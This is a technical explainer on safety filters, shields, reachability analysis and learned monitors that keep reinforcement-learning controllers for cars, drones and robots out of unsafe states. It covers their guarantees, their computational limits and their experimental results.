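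False alarms also arise when a designer protects only part of Ω\*. According to *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the safe set that a filter protects is often smaller than the largest possible one. For example, a cautious engineer might assume that the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the monitor would intervene at 50 metres, twice the distance the car needs. It would have no misses, and on an open road the driver might hardly notice the early braking. But in heavy traffic, where gaps of 50 metres are rare, the car would keep braking.

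### What a perfect filter would guarantee

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce a learning agent's performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their agent must maximise its expected return while having zero probability of ever entering the failure set. This requirement is much stricter than the limits used in constrained reinforcement learning, which can permit one collision per hundred flights.

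The agent trains in what they call a filtered environment, where every proposed action passes through the filter before anything happens. Their theorem makes three claims about it:

1. **Safe learning.** The machine never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever the agent proposes.
2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type, with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, also converges in the filtered environment.
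3. **No loss of final performance.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

Safe learning follows from the definition, because the machine starts in Ω\* and every action it carries out keeps it there. Learning also converges under the usual conditions, such as enough exploration, because the monitor, like a fixed shield, is effectively part of the agent's environment.

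The performance claim takes one more step. Return to the car with a gap of 26 metres, and suppose that in the long run braking at 4 is worth 70 points and braking at 8 is worth 60. An agent restricted to safe actions would choose 4 and expect 70 points. An agent in the filtered environment can also propose braking at 2, but the filter will turn this into a safe action worth at most 70. The best it can do is the same. In symbols, if Q(s, a) is the long-run value of carrying out action a in state s,

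max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

This equality holds in every state of Ω\*, so the best achievable return is also the same. The equality depends on both conditions of a perfect filter. If the filter allowed the unsafe action, the left side could be larger, since a car that doesn't slow down may arrive sooner. If the filter blocked braking at 4, the left side would fall to 60.

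"No loss" here means no loss compared with the best safe policy. The delivery drone that earned slightly more reward by flying through a risky gap would lose that advantage under a perfect filter, which would block it from the gap. The theorem guarantees that the drone can learn to do as well as the safe detour allows.

The guarantee also does not cover the policy without its filter, since the agent may never learn to stop proposing 2. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend building the filter first, training the policy with it in place, and deploying the two together.

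### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs some technical conditions on the sets and functions involved, and it needs bounded rewards. Four other assumptions matter more in practice.

**Ω\* must not be empty.** An action counts as safe only if every possible next state is in Ω\*, however unlikely that state may be. If a rare gust could knock the drone into a wall from anywhere, Ω\* would be empty. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances whose size is unknown but limited.

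**Every training run must start inside Ω\*.** The filter's definition does not cover dangerous states, where there may be no safe action to substitute.

**The environment must not change.** Oh and colleagues point out that engineers can reuse one filter for any number of tasks if the machine's behaviour and the failure set stay the same. If wear reduces the car's braking from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 to 33 metres, and the old filter misses the dangerous states between those distances.

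**A perfect filter must exist, and it must not change.** The argument depends most on this assumption. A filter can exist mathematically even if nobody has a way to compute it, and Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their φ also takes the true state as input, but a real filter has to work from sensor readings. According to *Physical AI*, such a filter needs correct optimisation, up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

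Even if all this holds, the theorem describes only the end result of learning and sets no limit on how long learning takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a problem with projection called action aliasing, in which many different unsafe proposals become the same safe action. If the highest safe speed is 7 metres per second, then proposals of 8, 12 and 20 all become 7 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no indication that 8 was nearly right.

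### Testing the theorem in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, also inside a wall, it gets more reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation.

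The car's observations contain 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for the exact method. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a value function, a neural network that estimates how safe a state is. From these they built two filters:

- The **value-based filter** passes an action if the network rates it as safe enough.
- The **rollout-based filter** simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It passes the action if the simulated car comes safely to rest.

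Each action the rollout-based filter passes is provably safe, because a car that has stopped can stay stopped. The filter therefore does not need an accurate value function.

For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained two agents without a filter. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), the same algorithm as the filtered agents, and each of its episodes ended at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep cost within a set limit. They ran each method five times with different random seeds and compared violations after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

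| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | Level with SAC | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, fewer than SAC or CPO | Some, fewer than SAC or CPO | Level with SAC | Level with SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Most | High | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO, no filter | Most | Second most | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low; level with SAC after longer training |

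The rollout-based filter also made learning faster in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered agent crashes often as it tries to drive fast near a wall, and that the filter replaces this wasted experience with useful driving. The gain was smaller in Goal because the car can often take a direct route without meeting an obstacle, which left the filter less to prevent.

These results support the claim about safe learning well, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about performance, because the rollout-based filter may not be perfect. It will block a safe action if its learned fallback cannot stop the car but a better one could. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks either, so the experiments show only that the filtered agents matched or beat two other methods.

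The count of zero also covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes the fallback's earlier training, which Oh and colleagues ran for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. For a real car, someone would have to do this earlier training in a simulator and rely on the simulator being accurate.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the performance claim more directly, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A point moves along a line, with limited acceleration, and must stay between −1 and 1. This is the braking car example again, with a wall at each end. The reward increases towards −2 and 2, beyond the walls, so the agent always has a reason to cross. An agent trained behind a filter built from the exact solution scored −219.40 without a violation, almost matching the best possible safe controller's score of −219.37.

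### What happens when the filter is imperfect

Most of Zhang and colleagues' work concerns a learned filter, also called FAITH. They apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to it but state that the result does not guarantee that their deployed controller is safe, because the filter only approximates a perfect one.

If a fixed filter has false alarms but no misses, the machine stays safe and the agent still converges, though the best policy the filter allows may be worse than the best safe one. How much worse depends on which safe states the filter blocks, not just how many. A delivery drone performs just as well if the filter wrongly blocks a thousand states in a corner it never visits, but it can't make the delivery if the filter wrongly blocks the only doorway.

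Missed unsafe states are more troublesome, because a learning agent may seek them out. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter with a penalty for unsafe actions. In one experiment, they cut the maximum penalty to a quarter. On the line between two walls, the share of safe runs fell from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the average return rose from about −221 to −208. The reward lay beyond the walls, and the weakened filter no longer stopped the agent from going there to maximise it. The same change in their version of the Circle task left 95 per cent of runs safe. The damage from a weak filter therefore depends heavily on whether the task rewards the agent for moving towards the states the filter misses.

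A common precaution is to add a margin. In the basic version, described in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), the fallback takes over whenever an action's predicted safety value falls below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe actions but also blocks more safe ones. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for their value-based filter and kept the best for each task, 0.4 in Goal and 0.1 in Circle, but the filter still had misses.

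Training the policy with the filter in place is still worthwhile when the filter is imperfect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter's corrections and added them afterwards, its return in Circle fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. When they took a finished filter and trained a new policy with it in place, as Oh and colleagues recommend, the return was 18.5 and every run was safe.

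Learned filters can also come close to perfect on much more complicated machines. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, 80 per cent of 4,096 runs were safe. With the FAITH filter, 99.95 per cent were safe, and the robot kept 97 per cent of its return. The remaining unsafe runs, about two, were avoidable because the robot started each run standing still outside the protected area and could have stayed there.

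In a harder version, something pushed the robot at the start of each run, and 85 per cent of runs were safe. The push could put the robot in a dangerous state, for which Oh and colleagues' definition of a perfect filter prescribes no action. FAITH is designed to choose the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. Some of the failures in the other 15 per cent may have been impossible to prevent after the push, while a better filter might have prevented others. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which were which, because nobody knows the largest safe set for this robot.

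## How are unsafe states computed from a model, and where does the computation stop?

For the braking car, one formula separates safe states from dangerous ones, but most machines have no such formula. Engineers give a program the failure states and a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the program works backwards from failure to find the dangerous states. It finds the exact set on a small grid, but usually has to approximate it for a machine with a dozen continuous quantities.

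### Working backwards from a collision

Könighofer and colleagues compute a shield for their delivery drone by replacing the probabilities in the Markov decision process with the moves of an opponent, the wind. After the drone chooses a direction, the wind can choose any outcome the model permits, however unlikely.

The program keeps a set of unsafe cells, which at first contains only the cells where the drone hits a building. In each round, it adds every cell from which the wind can push the drone into the set, whatever the drone does. It stops when a round adds no cells.

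In a simplified version, the drone can fly only north or east. Columns 1 to 6 run west to east, and rows A to F run south to north. The wind can turn either move into a diagonal move north-east. A building fills cells 5A to 5D, and the air north of it is clear.

- **Round 1** adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, flying east hits the building, and flying north could end in 5B. The same applies one and two rows up.
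- **Round 2** adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, flying north could end in 4C, and flying east leads to 4B or 4C.
- **Round 3** adds 2A, because flying north could end in 3B and flying east leads to 3A or 3B.
- **Round 4** adds nothing. From 1A, for example, the drone can fly north and will arrive in 1B or 2B, which are both safe.

The drone in 2A is three columns from the building, but three gusts in a row would carry it through 3B and 4C into the wall at 5D.

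The shield follows from this map. In 3C it allows north and blocks east, because flying east could end in 4C. It blocks an action only if the wind could then cause a collision whatever the drone does next, so it is a perfect monitor for this model. If the drone could also hover without the wind moving it, all six dangerous cells would be safe.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the temperature or the parcel's destination.

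In Könighofer and colleagues' first experiment, a drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. They designed the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide, so the shield's guarantee held however that drone flew. They trained agents with and without the shield, five times each. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time, because the shield prevented collisions with the other drone, which were the hard part of the task to learn to avoid.

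### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield can rule out too many actions. No drone can exclude every collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, and if the model assumes that every sensor can fail at any moment, there may be no safe action left. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe shields that use the probabilities and tolerate a small risk.

Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a failure state within h steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state. For any other state, x₀(s) is 0, and for longer horizons

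x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_(h−1)(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of a single action as the same sum without the minimum. This risk is the chance of failure if the machine takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most ε, a limit the designer chooses.

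Suppose the wind diverts the drone on 5 per cent of its moves. For the six cells that the worst-case shield classed as dangerous, the lowest achievable risks over 20 steps are:

| Cell | Lowest risk of a collision |
|---|---|
| 4A | 14.3% |
| 4B | 9.8% |
| 4C | 5% |
| 3A | 0.7% |
| 3B | 0.25% |
| 2A | 0.01% |

From 4A, the drone has to fly north three times beside the building, with a 5 per cent chance of crashing each time, so the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95³. From 2A, the drone crashes only if three gusts hit it in a row. With ε set to 0.03, the shield would let the drone use the last three cells but would try to keep it out of the first three.

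If the drone ends up in 4A anyway, no action meets the limit. The shield described by Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the least risky action, here north. Their software computes the risk of every action once and stores it, so a designer can try another value of ε without repeating the computation. Someone still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer say can take considerable effort and expertise.

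The horizon h is finite because an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a limit on risk over unlimited time would be nearly as strict as a worst-case shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. If h is too short, the shield will not account for a violation one step beyond the horizon, even if that violation is already unavoidable.

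Their second experiment shows the effect of ε. The drone had to pass buildings in wind. The wind's direction varied from cell to cell, and it displaced the drone 5 per cent of the time. The horizon was 20 steps.

| Shield | Learned route | Learning and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high collision risk | Slower and lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls | Fastest learning and highest reward |
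| ε = 0 | All the way around the buildings | Lower final reward |

Lower values of ε led to fewer collisions during training. Allowing a little risk helped because the shield ruled out the worst routes and left a useful short one open.

### When each step gets a new risk limit

A shield that checks risk against ε at every step does not keep the total risk below ε. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10 per cent chance of failure. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.1.

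At the first step the shield allows B, because taking B once and A afterwards carries a risk of exactly 0.1. If the machine survives, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state and allows B again for the same reason. A policy that chooses B every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

The shield could instead record that the machine has already taken B and block B from then on. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the machine for past risks that did no harm. Their shield therefore limits the risk that each decision makes unavoidable, which is weaker than limiting the risk over the whole mission.

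Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that adding memory would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a gust is equally likely to carry the drone into a left or a right street, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. Each street has a shortcut that always ends in a crash and a detour that never does. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the left street meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right street. A policy that takes the shortcut in whichever street the drone enters always crashes.

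On any one flight, the shield observes the policy's choice in only one street. If it allows both shortcuts, it allows the policy that always crashes, but if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problem has no shield that can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. With a limit of zero, the ordinary worst-case shield does both. Oh and colleagues' perfect filter avoids this conflict because its definition requires the probability of failure to be zero.

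For other limits, each kind of shield involves a trade-off. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the street it cannot see. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a zero-risk shield permits. Their optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A third kind fixes in advance which choices it allows, for example by allowing the shortcut only in the left street. It can learn these permissions from flight logs, though it may need a great many logs. It must also wait until a flight is over before adding new permissions, because changing them after each step can break the guarantee, as Heck and colleagues prove.

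Other methods divide up a budget. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step a risk limit and proves that the total risk stays below ε if these limits add up to no more than ε and a safe backup policy meets the overall limit from the start. In the four-step task, splitting the budget of 0.1 equally would allow 0.025 per step and block B throughout, while assigning all of it to the first step would allow B only there. *ProSh* (2025) attaches the remaining budget to the state, so a risk that is allowed early in a mission can be forbidden at the same position later. Its budget is an expected cost, with later costs counting for less. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with safety limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent, in environments with up to 100,000 states.

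All these shields assume that the designer knows the probabilities, or at least has reliable bounds on them.

### Continuous motion: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the same backward reasoning to continuous motion, such as a real drone's flight, instead of jumps between cells. An engineer has to supply the equations of motion, the limits on the controls and on disturbances such as wind, and a function ℓ(s) that measures the distance to failure and is zero or negative in a failure state.

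The method computes a value V(s), which is the smallest distance to failure that the machine will reach if it uses its best controls and the disturbance does its worst. Divided into short time steps, the calculation starts with V = ℓ and repeats

V_new(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a, min over d, of V_old(s′) )

where a is the machine's action, d is the disturbance and s′ is the state they lead to. The machine tries to make V large and the disturbance tries to make it small, just as the drone and the wind oppose each other on the grid. Repeating the update looks further into the future.

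For the car approaching a lorry, the result is V = gap − v²/(2b), the distance left after full braking. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, V is 20 − 25 = −5, so the state is dangerous. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes the set of states where V is zero or less, known as the backward reachable tube. From these states, the worst disturbance can force a failure within the chosen time, whatever the controller does.

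The computation also yields an emergency controller, which always steers towards higher values of V. Nearly all the work takes place before the machine starts moving, and most of it is computing V at every point of a grid. Schoellig and colleagues note that the filter then only has to evaluate the stored value function.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids computing V everywhere. The engineer supplies a function m(s) that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A common rule requires each action to satisfy

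m(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × m(present state)

with k between 0 and 1. The margin m can shrink, but only by a fraction k in each cycle, so it never becomes negative. If the policy proposes an action that breaks this rule, the filter finds the closest action that obeys it.

For the car, let the margin m be the distance left after full braking, and let a cycle last a tenth of a second. At a steady 20 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 2 metres per cycle. With k = 1, the filter permits this until the margin is 2 metres, which is a gap of 27 metres. With k = 0.1, the margin must be at least 20 metres, so the filter starts slowing the car at a gap of 45 metres. Smaller values of k make the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

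The function must also be valid, meaning that in every state of the safe region some available action satisfies the rule. If m were just the gap to the lorry, a car at 20 metres per second with a gap of 1 metre would have a positive margin but could not keep it positive. Schoellig and colleagues say that valid functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, and that the region these functions certify is usually smaller than the largest safe set.

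*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this step for linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control input. The method starts with a convex set that the controller can keep the machine in. The barrier function is 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which that set must be scaled for the present state to lie on its edge. Existing tools can compute such sets for linear systems with many dimensions, and the researchers tested the method on a simulated chain of pendulums with ten state variables. On a real electric motor drive, the filter never took more than 28.04 of the 150 microseconds available per cycle. Most robots are nonlinear, so the method does not directly apply to them.

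### Predictive filters and somewhere safe to end

A predictive filter checks each action the policy proposes, without computing a map of unsafe states. In each cycle, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps the machine within its limits, and brings it to a terminal set, a region where it can remain safe indefinitely. If the proposed action can begin such a sequence, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible.

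A rollout-based filter, like the one Oh and colleagues built for their simulated car, tests a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. Schoellig and colleagues call this method model predictive shielding and treat it as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter.

| Method | What an engineer must supply | Work before operation | Work in each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, limits on controls and disturbances, failure states | Computing V across the state space | Evaluating V |
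| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function | Finding the function and proving it valid | Adjusting one action |
| Predictive filter | Model, limits and a terminal set | Finding the terminal set | Planning a whole manoeuvre |
| Rollout-based filter | Model, limits, backup policy and a safe end state | Designing or training the backup policy | Simulating one or more manoeuvres |

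The terminal set can be small because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a longer planning horizon enlarges the region from which the machine can reach it. But the set has to exist, because a car can follow a plan that is safe for two seconds and still be moving at the end of it, just about to hit the lorry.

For a wheeled robot on level ground, standing still usually works, provided the plan is long enough for the robot to stop. Park and colleagues simulated vehicles at a crossroads with a top speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, so stopping from top speed takes 6.7 seconds. The filter planned 67 steps ahead, which is just enough if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

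A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its plan has to end in a manoeuvre it can keep repeating, such as circling at a constant height over clear ground. The filter on the X-62A used a level turn as its backup for this reason. The aircraft can keep circling only as long as its fuel lasts. A four-rotor drone can hover until its battery runs low, and then needs somewhere to land.

An emergency stop that cuts power to a walking robot's motors may make it fall. The robot's fallback therefore has to keep it balanced, which may be nearly as difficult as walking. If the designer cannot identify a safe end state, the filter has nothing to check its plans against.

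### How far a grid can go

Reachability grids become too large for a computer's memory for the same reason a table of the drone's actions does. With 100 points per dimension, six dimensions need 10¹² points and the drone's twelve need 10²⁴. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, estimates that storing one number per point takes several terabytes in six dimensions. At eight bytes per number, twelve dimensions would take about eight trillion terabytes. The textbook adds that a robot arm with d joints usually has at least 2d state variables, since each joint has a position and a speed. A six-joint arm therefore usually has at least twelve, the number the drone has. Trying every combination of motor commands at each point multiplies the computation further.

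The practical limit is about six continuous dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, puts it at roughly five or six, and Wabersich and colleagues say the method is typically tractable below six. These figures assume that the computation runs before the machine starts, without a tight time limit.

Computing the unsafe set while the machine is running is harder, but useful when the wind or the road surface changes. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that solves a standard three-dimensional problem, in which one aircraft avoids another, in 9 milliseconds. A four-dimensional pursuit problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension. With 51 points it takes 0.22 seconds, which is nearly seven times the length of a cycle for a controller running at 30 cycles per second. The 31-point grid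 is coarse. Over a distance of 100 metres, its points would be more than 3 metres apart.

Weekly and Bayen's program is up to 17.5 times as fast as a widely used alternative at the same numerical precision. Adding even one more dimension at 31 points would more than cancel that speedup, because it multiplies the number of points by 31. They say that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". Above four dimensions, they recommend splitting the problem into smaller parts or using neural networks to approximate V.

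The limit applies to dense grids and general nonlinear motion. Linear systems have shortcuts, as the ten-variable pendulum chain shows, and engineers can split some nonlinear machines into parts and analyse them separately. A predictive filter needs no grid, but it has to find a good plan within each control cycle, and its search can miss one.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Some limits would remain even on an infinitely fast computer. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the correct answer in finite time for every input. Undecidability applies to a whole class of models, so a particular model in the class may still be easy to solve.

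A hybrid automaton is a model that combines continuous motion with discrete modes. A drone might have modes for climbing, cruising and landing, each with its own equations and rules for switching to the next. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that even simple reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata, which means no program can determine for every such model whether it can reach a failure state.

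The question is decidable for some restricted kinds of model. One is the timed automaton, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. Another is the initialised rectangular automaton, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range and is reset whenever a change of mode alters that range. These can describe a landing procedure with time limits, but not the full motion of a drone in wind. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) states that whether a program can always compute a shield that blocks as little as possible depends on whether the number of states is finite and whether the motion is linear.

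Hidden information causes a different problem. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the machine doesn't see its state directly. A drone in fog may know only that a wall is somewhere ahead, and has to base its decisions on everything it has observed so far. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for such models is hard or even undecidable. Which of the two applies depends on the question:

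| Question about a finite, partially observed model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can the machine avoid failure with probability 1, forever? | Decidable, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model |
| Can it reach a goal with at least a given probability between 0 and 1, with no time limit? | Undecidable |
| How close to 1 can its chance of reaching a goal be? | No algorithm can approximate this for every model |
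| What is its best chance of staying safe forever? | Comparing it with a given threshold is undecidable, but these results do not rule out approximating it |

The first answer comes from *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) and the rest from *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020). Despite the undecidability results, a shield that tolerates no risk is still computable in principle. So is a shield with a finite horizon, because there are only finitely many sequences of observations to consider. With four possible observations and 20 steps, there are about 10¹² such sequences, so the computation can still be impractical. Könighofer and colleagues describe an option that requires less computation, which is to allow only a subset of the safe actions and accept that the shield will be conservative.

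### What approximation gives up

When the exact set of unsafe states cannot be computed, a designer can choose which kind of error to accept. Suppose a grid for the braking car has a cell that covers speeds from 18 to 20 metres per second and gaps from 24 to 26 metres. A car travelling at 18 metres per second with a 26-metre gap needs 20 metres to stop, so it can stop in time, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a 24-metre gap needs 25 metres and will hit the lorry.

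If part of the cell is dangerous, the program can treat the whole cell as dangerous. Doing this throughout produces an inner approximation, a set that lies entirely inside the true safe set. It has no misses if the model is correct, but the slower car will get a false alarm. Alternatively, the program can check only the centre of the cell, which produces an unsound approximation. A car at 19 metres per second needs 22.6 metres to stop and has 25, so the program would label the whole cell safe and miss the collision at its fast end.

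A finer grid reduces both kinds of error. But Weekly and Bayen found that switching to less precise arithmetic changed the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of cells in their four-dimensional problems. They advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

False alarms are easier to tolerate if their frequency has a limit. The sampling filter from Park and colleagues, which intervenes when none of its N sampled plans is safe, comes with one. They prove that if

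N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, an intervention means that the chance of drawing a safe plan was at most ε. Here ε limits how easily the filter could have overlooked a safe plan and has nothing to do with the risk of a crash. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 samples.

The guarantee depends on how the filter generates its samples. Park and colleagues tested a simulated robot at thousands of positions among obstacles and counted how often the filter intervened:

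| ε | Samples | Interventions, plans spread over several routes | Interventions, plans clustered around one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Taking 20 times as many samples reduced interventions by less than 4 per cent, while spreading the plans over several routes reduced them by about 18 per cent. A filter that checks only routes to the left of an obstacle can meet its limit and still miss an easy path to the right. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is therefore not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

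At the simulated crossroads, a learned policy controlling five vehicles crashed in 15 of 100 test runs without their filter and in none with it. The filter intervened in 38 runs, so at least 23 of them would have ended safely without it.

Neural networks can approximate V in far more dimensions than a grid can, but an approximation error can make a dangerous state appear safe. Borquez and colleagues used a network for their simulated rocket because its six dimensions were too many for a grid. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the network on sampled states to bound its error with high confidence, which is weaker than a proof for every state. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

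*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) measures how often such errors lead to collisions when a simulated four-rotor drone with ten state variables flies among spheres. Each method marks certain states as safe, and the drone then starts from those states and follows that method's safety policy. With DeepReach, the type of network that Borquez and colleagues used, between 0.1 and 13.2 per cent of flights ended in a collision, depending on the obstacles. The paper's new method reduced this to between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent, partly by being more cautious. It marked 99.5 per cent of a reference set of safe states as safe among sparse obstacles, but only 79 per cent among dense ones.

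## How well can a monitor learn unsafe states from examples?

The methods for computing unsafe states all need a model of the machine, and sometimes nobody has a usable one. For example, a robot may walk on loose stones or fold cloth, whose motion is hard to put into equations. The policy may also be inaccessible. A company that buys a drone with a sealed controller may have thousands of flight logs but no way to inspect the network inside. It can still use logs of flights that ended well and flights that crashed to train a second program to tell the two apart while there is still time to act.

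### A monitor built on the agent's own estimates

Zolfagharian and colleagues took this approach in SMARLA, a monitor for deep reinforcement learning agents developed in 2023 and 2024. It works with agents that choose from a short list of actions by comparing Q-values. An action's Q-value is an estimate of the total reward the agent will get if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A drone's network might output a Q-value for each of north, east, south and west, and the drone flies in the direction with the highest value. SMARLA uses only these numbers, so it doesn't matter whether the agent navigates by camera or by satellite.

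To build the monitor, the engineers first run the trained agent from many starting states. They label each complete run, or episode, unsafe if it contains a safety violation and safe otherwise.

They then group similar states, because few states occur twice. They divide every Q-value by a number d and round up, and states whose results match for every action go into the same group. Suppose d is 5 and the drone can only fly north or east. A state with Q-values of 78 and 41 gives 16 and 9, and so does a state with 76 and 44, so they share a group. A state with 76 and 46 gives 16 and 10, so it goes into a different group. In one task, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

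Each episode now becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which groups the agent visited, though not in what order. The engineers use these rows to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees each fitted to a different random sample of the episodes. The forest averages the trees' predictions to estimate the probability that an episode is unsafe.

During operation, the monitor updates the row after every step and recalculates the probability. It also computes a 95 per cent confidence interval:

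average prediction ± 1.96 × σ/√m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare three rules. The first raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 per cent, the second when the average does, and the third when the lower end does. If 100 trees give an average of 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the upper end is 50.9 per cent, so only the first rule raises an alarm. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, the upper end would be 47.9 per cent and no rule would raise an alarm. The interval therefore measures only how precisely the trees' average is estimated, and adding trees narrows it without adding any evidence about crashes.

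Relying on Q-values has two drawbacks that a braking-distance formula avoids. Q-values measure expected reward, so if the agent wrongly predicts a clear road, the monitor receives the Q-values for a clear road. Retraining the agent also changes its Q-values, so the monitor then needs new training data.

### What SMARLA caught and what it missed

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 new episodes for each. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and must not let the cart stray too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and must not cross the left edge of the track. In Highway Driving, a car earns rewards for speed on a three-lane road and must not hit other vehicles.

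With the upper-end rule, SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car, but only 40 of 59 in Highway Driving. The choice of rule affected false alarms and warning time as follows:

| Task | Alarm when 50% is reached by | False alarms | Average steps of warning | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Upper end | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Mountain-Car | Average | 1 | 62.7 | 32 |
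| Mountain-Car | Lower end | 1 | 50.8 | 19 |
| Cart-Pole | Upper end | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Cart-Pole | Average | 2 | 96.5 | 46 |
| Cart-Pole | Lower end | 0 | 83.4 | 8 |
| Highway Driving | Upper end | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | Average | 40 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | Lower end | 38 | 3.0 | 1 |

In the first two tasks, a designer can accept a few false alarms to get a much earlier warning. In Highway Driving, the rule makes little difference, and the warning is always short.

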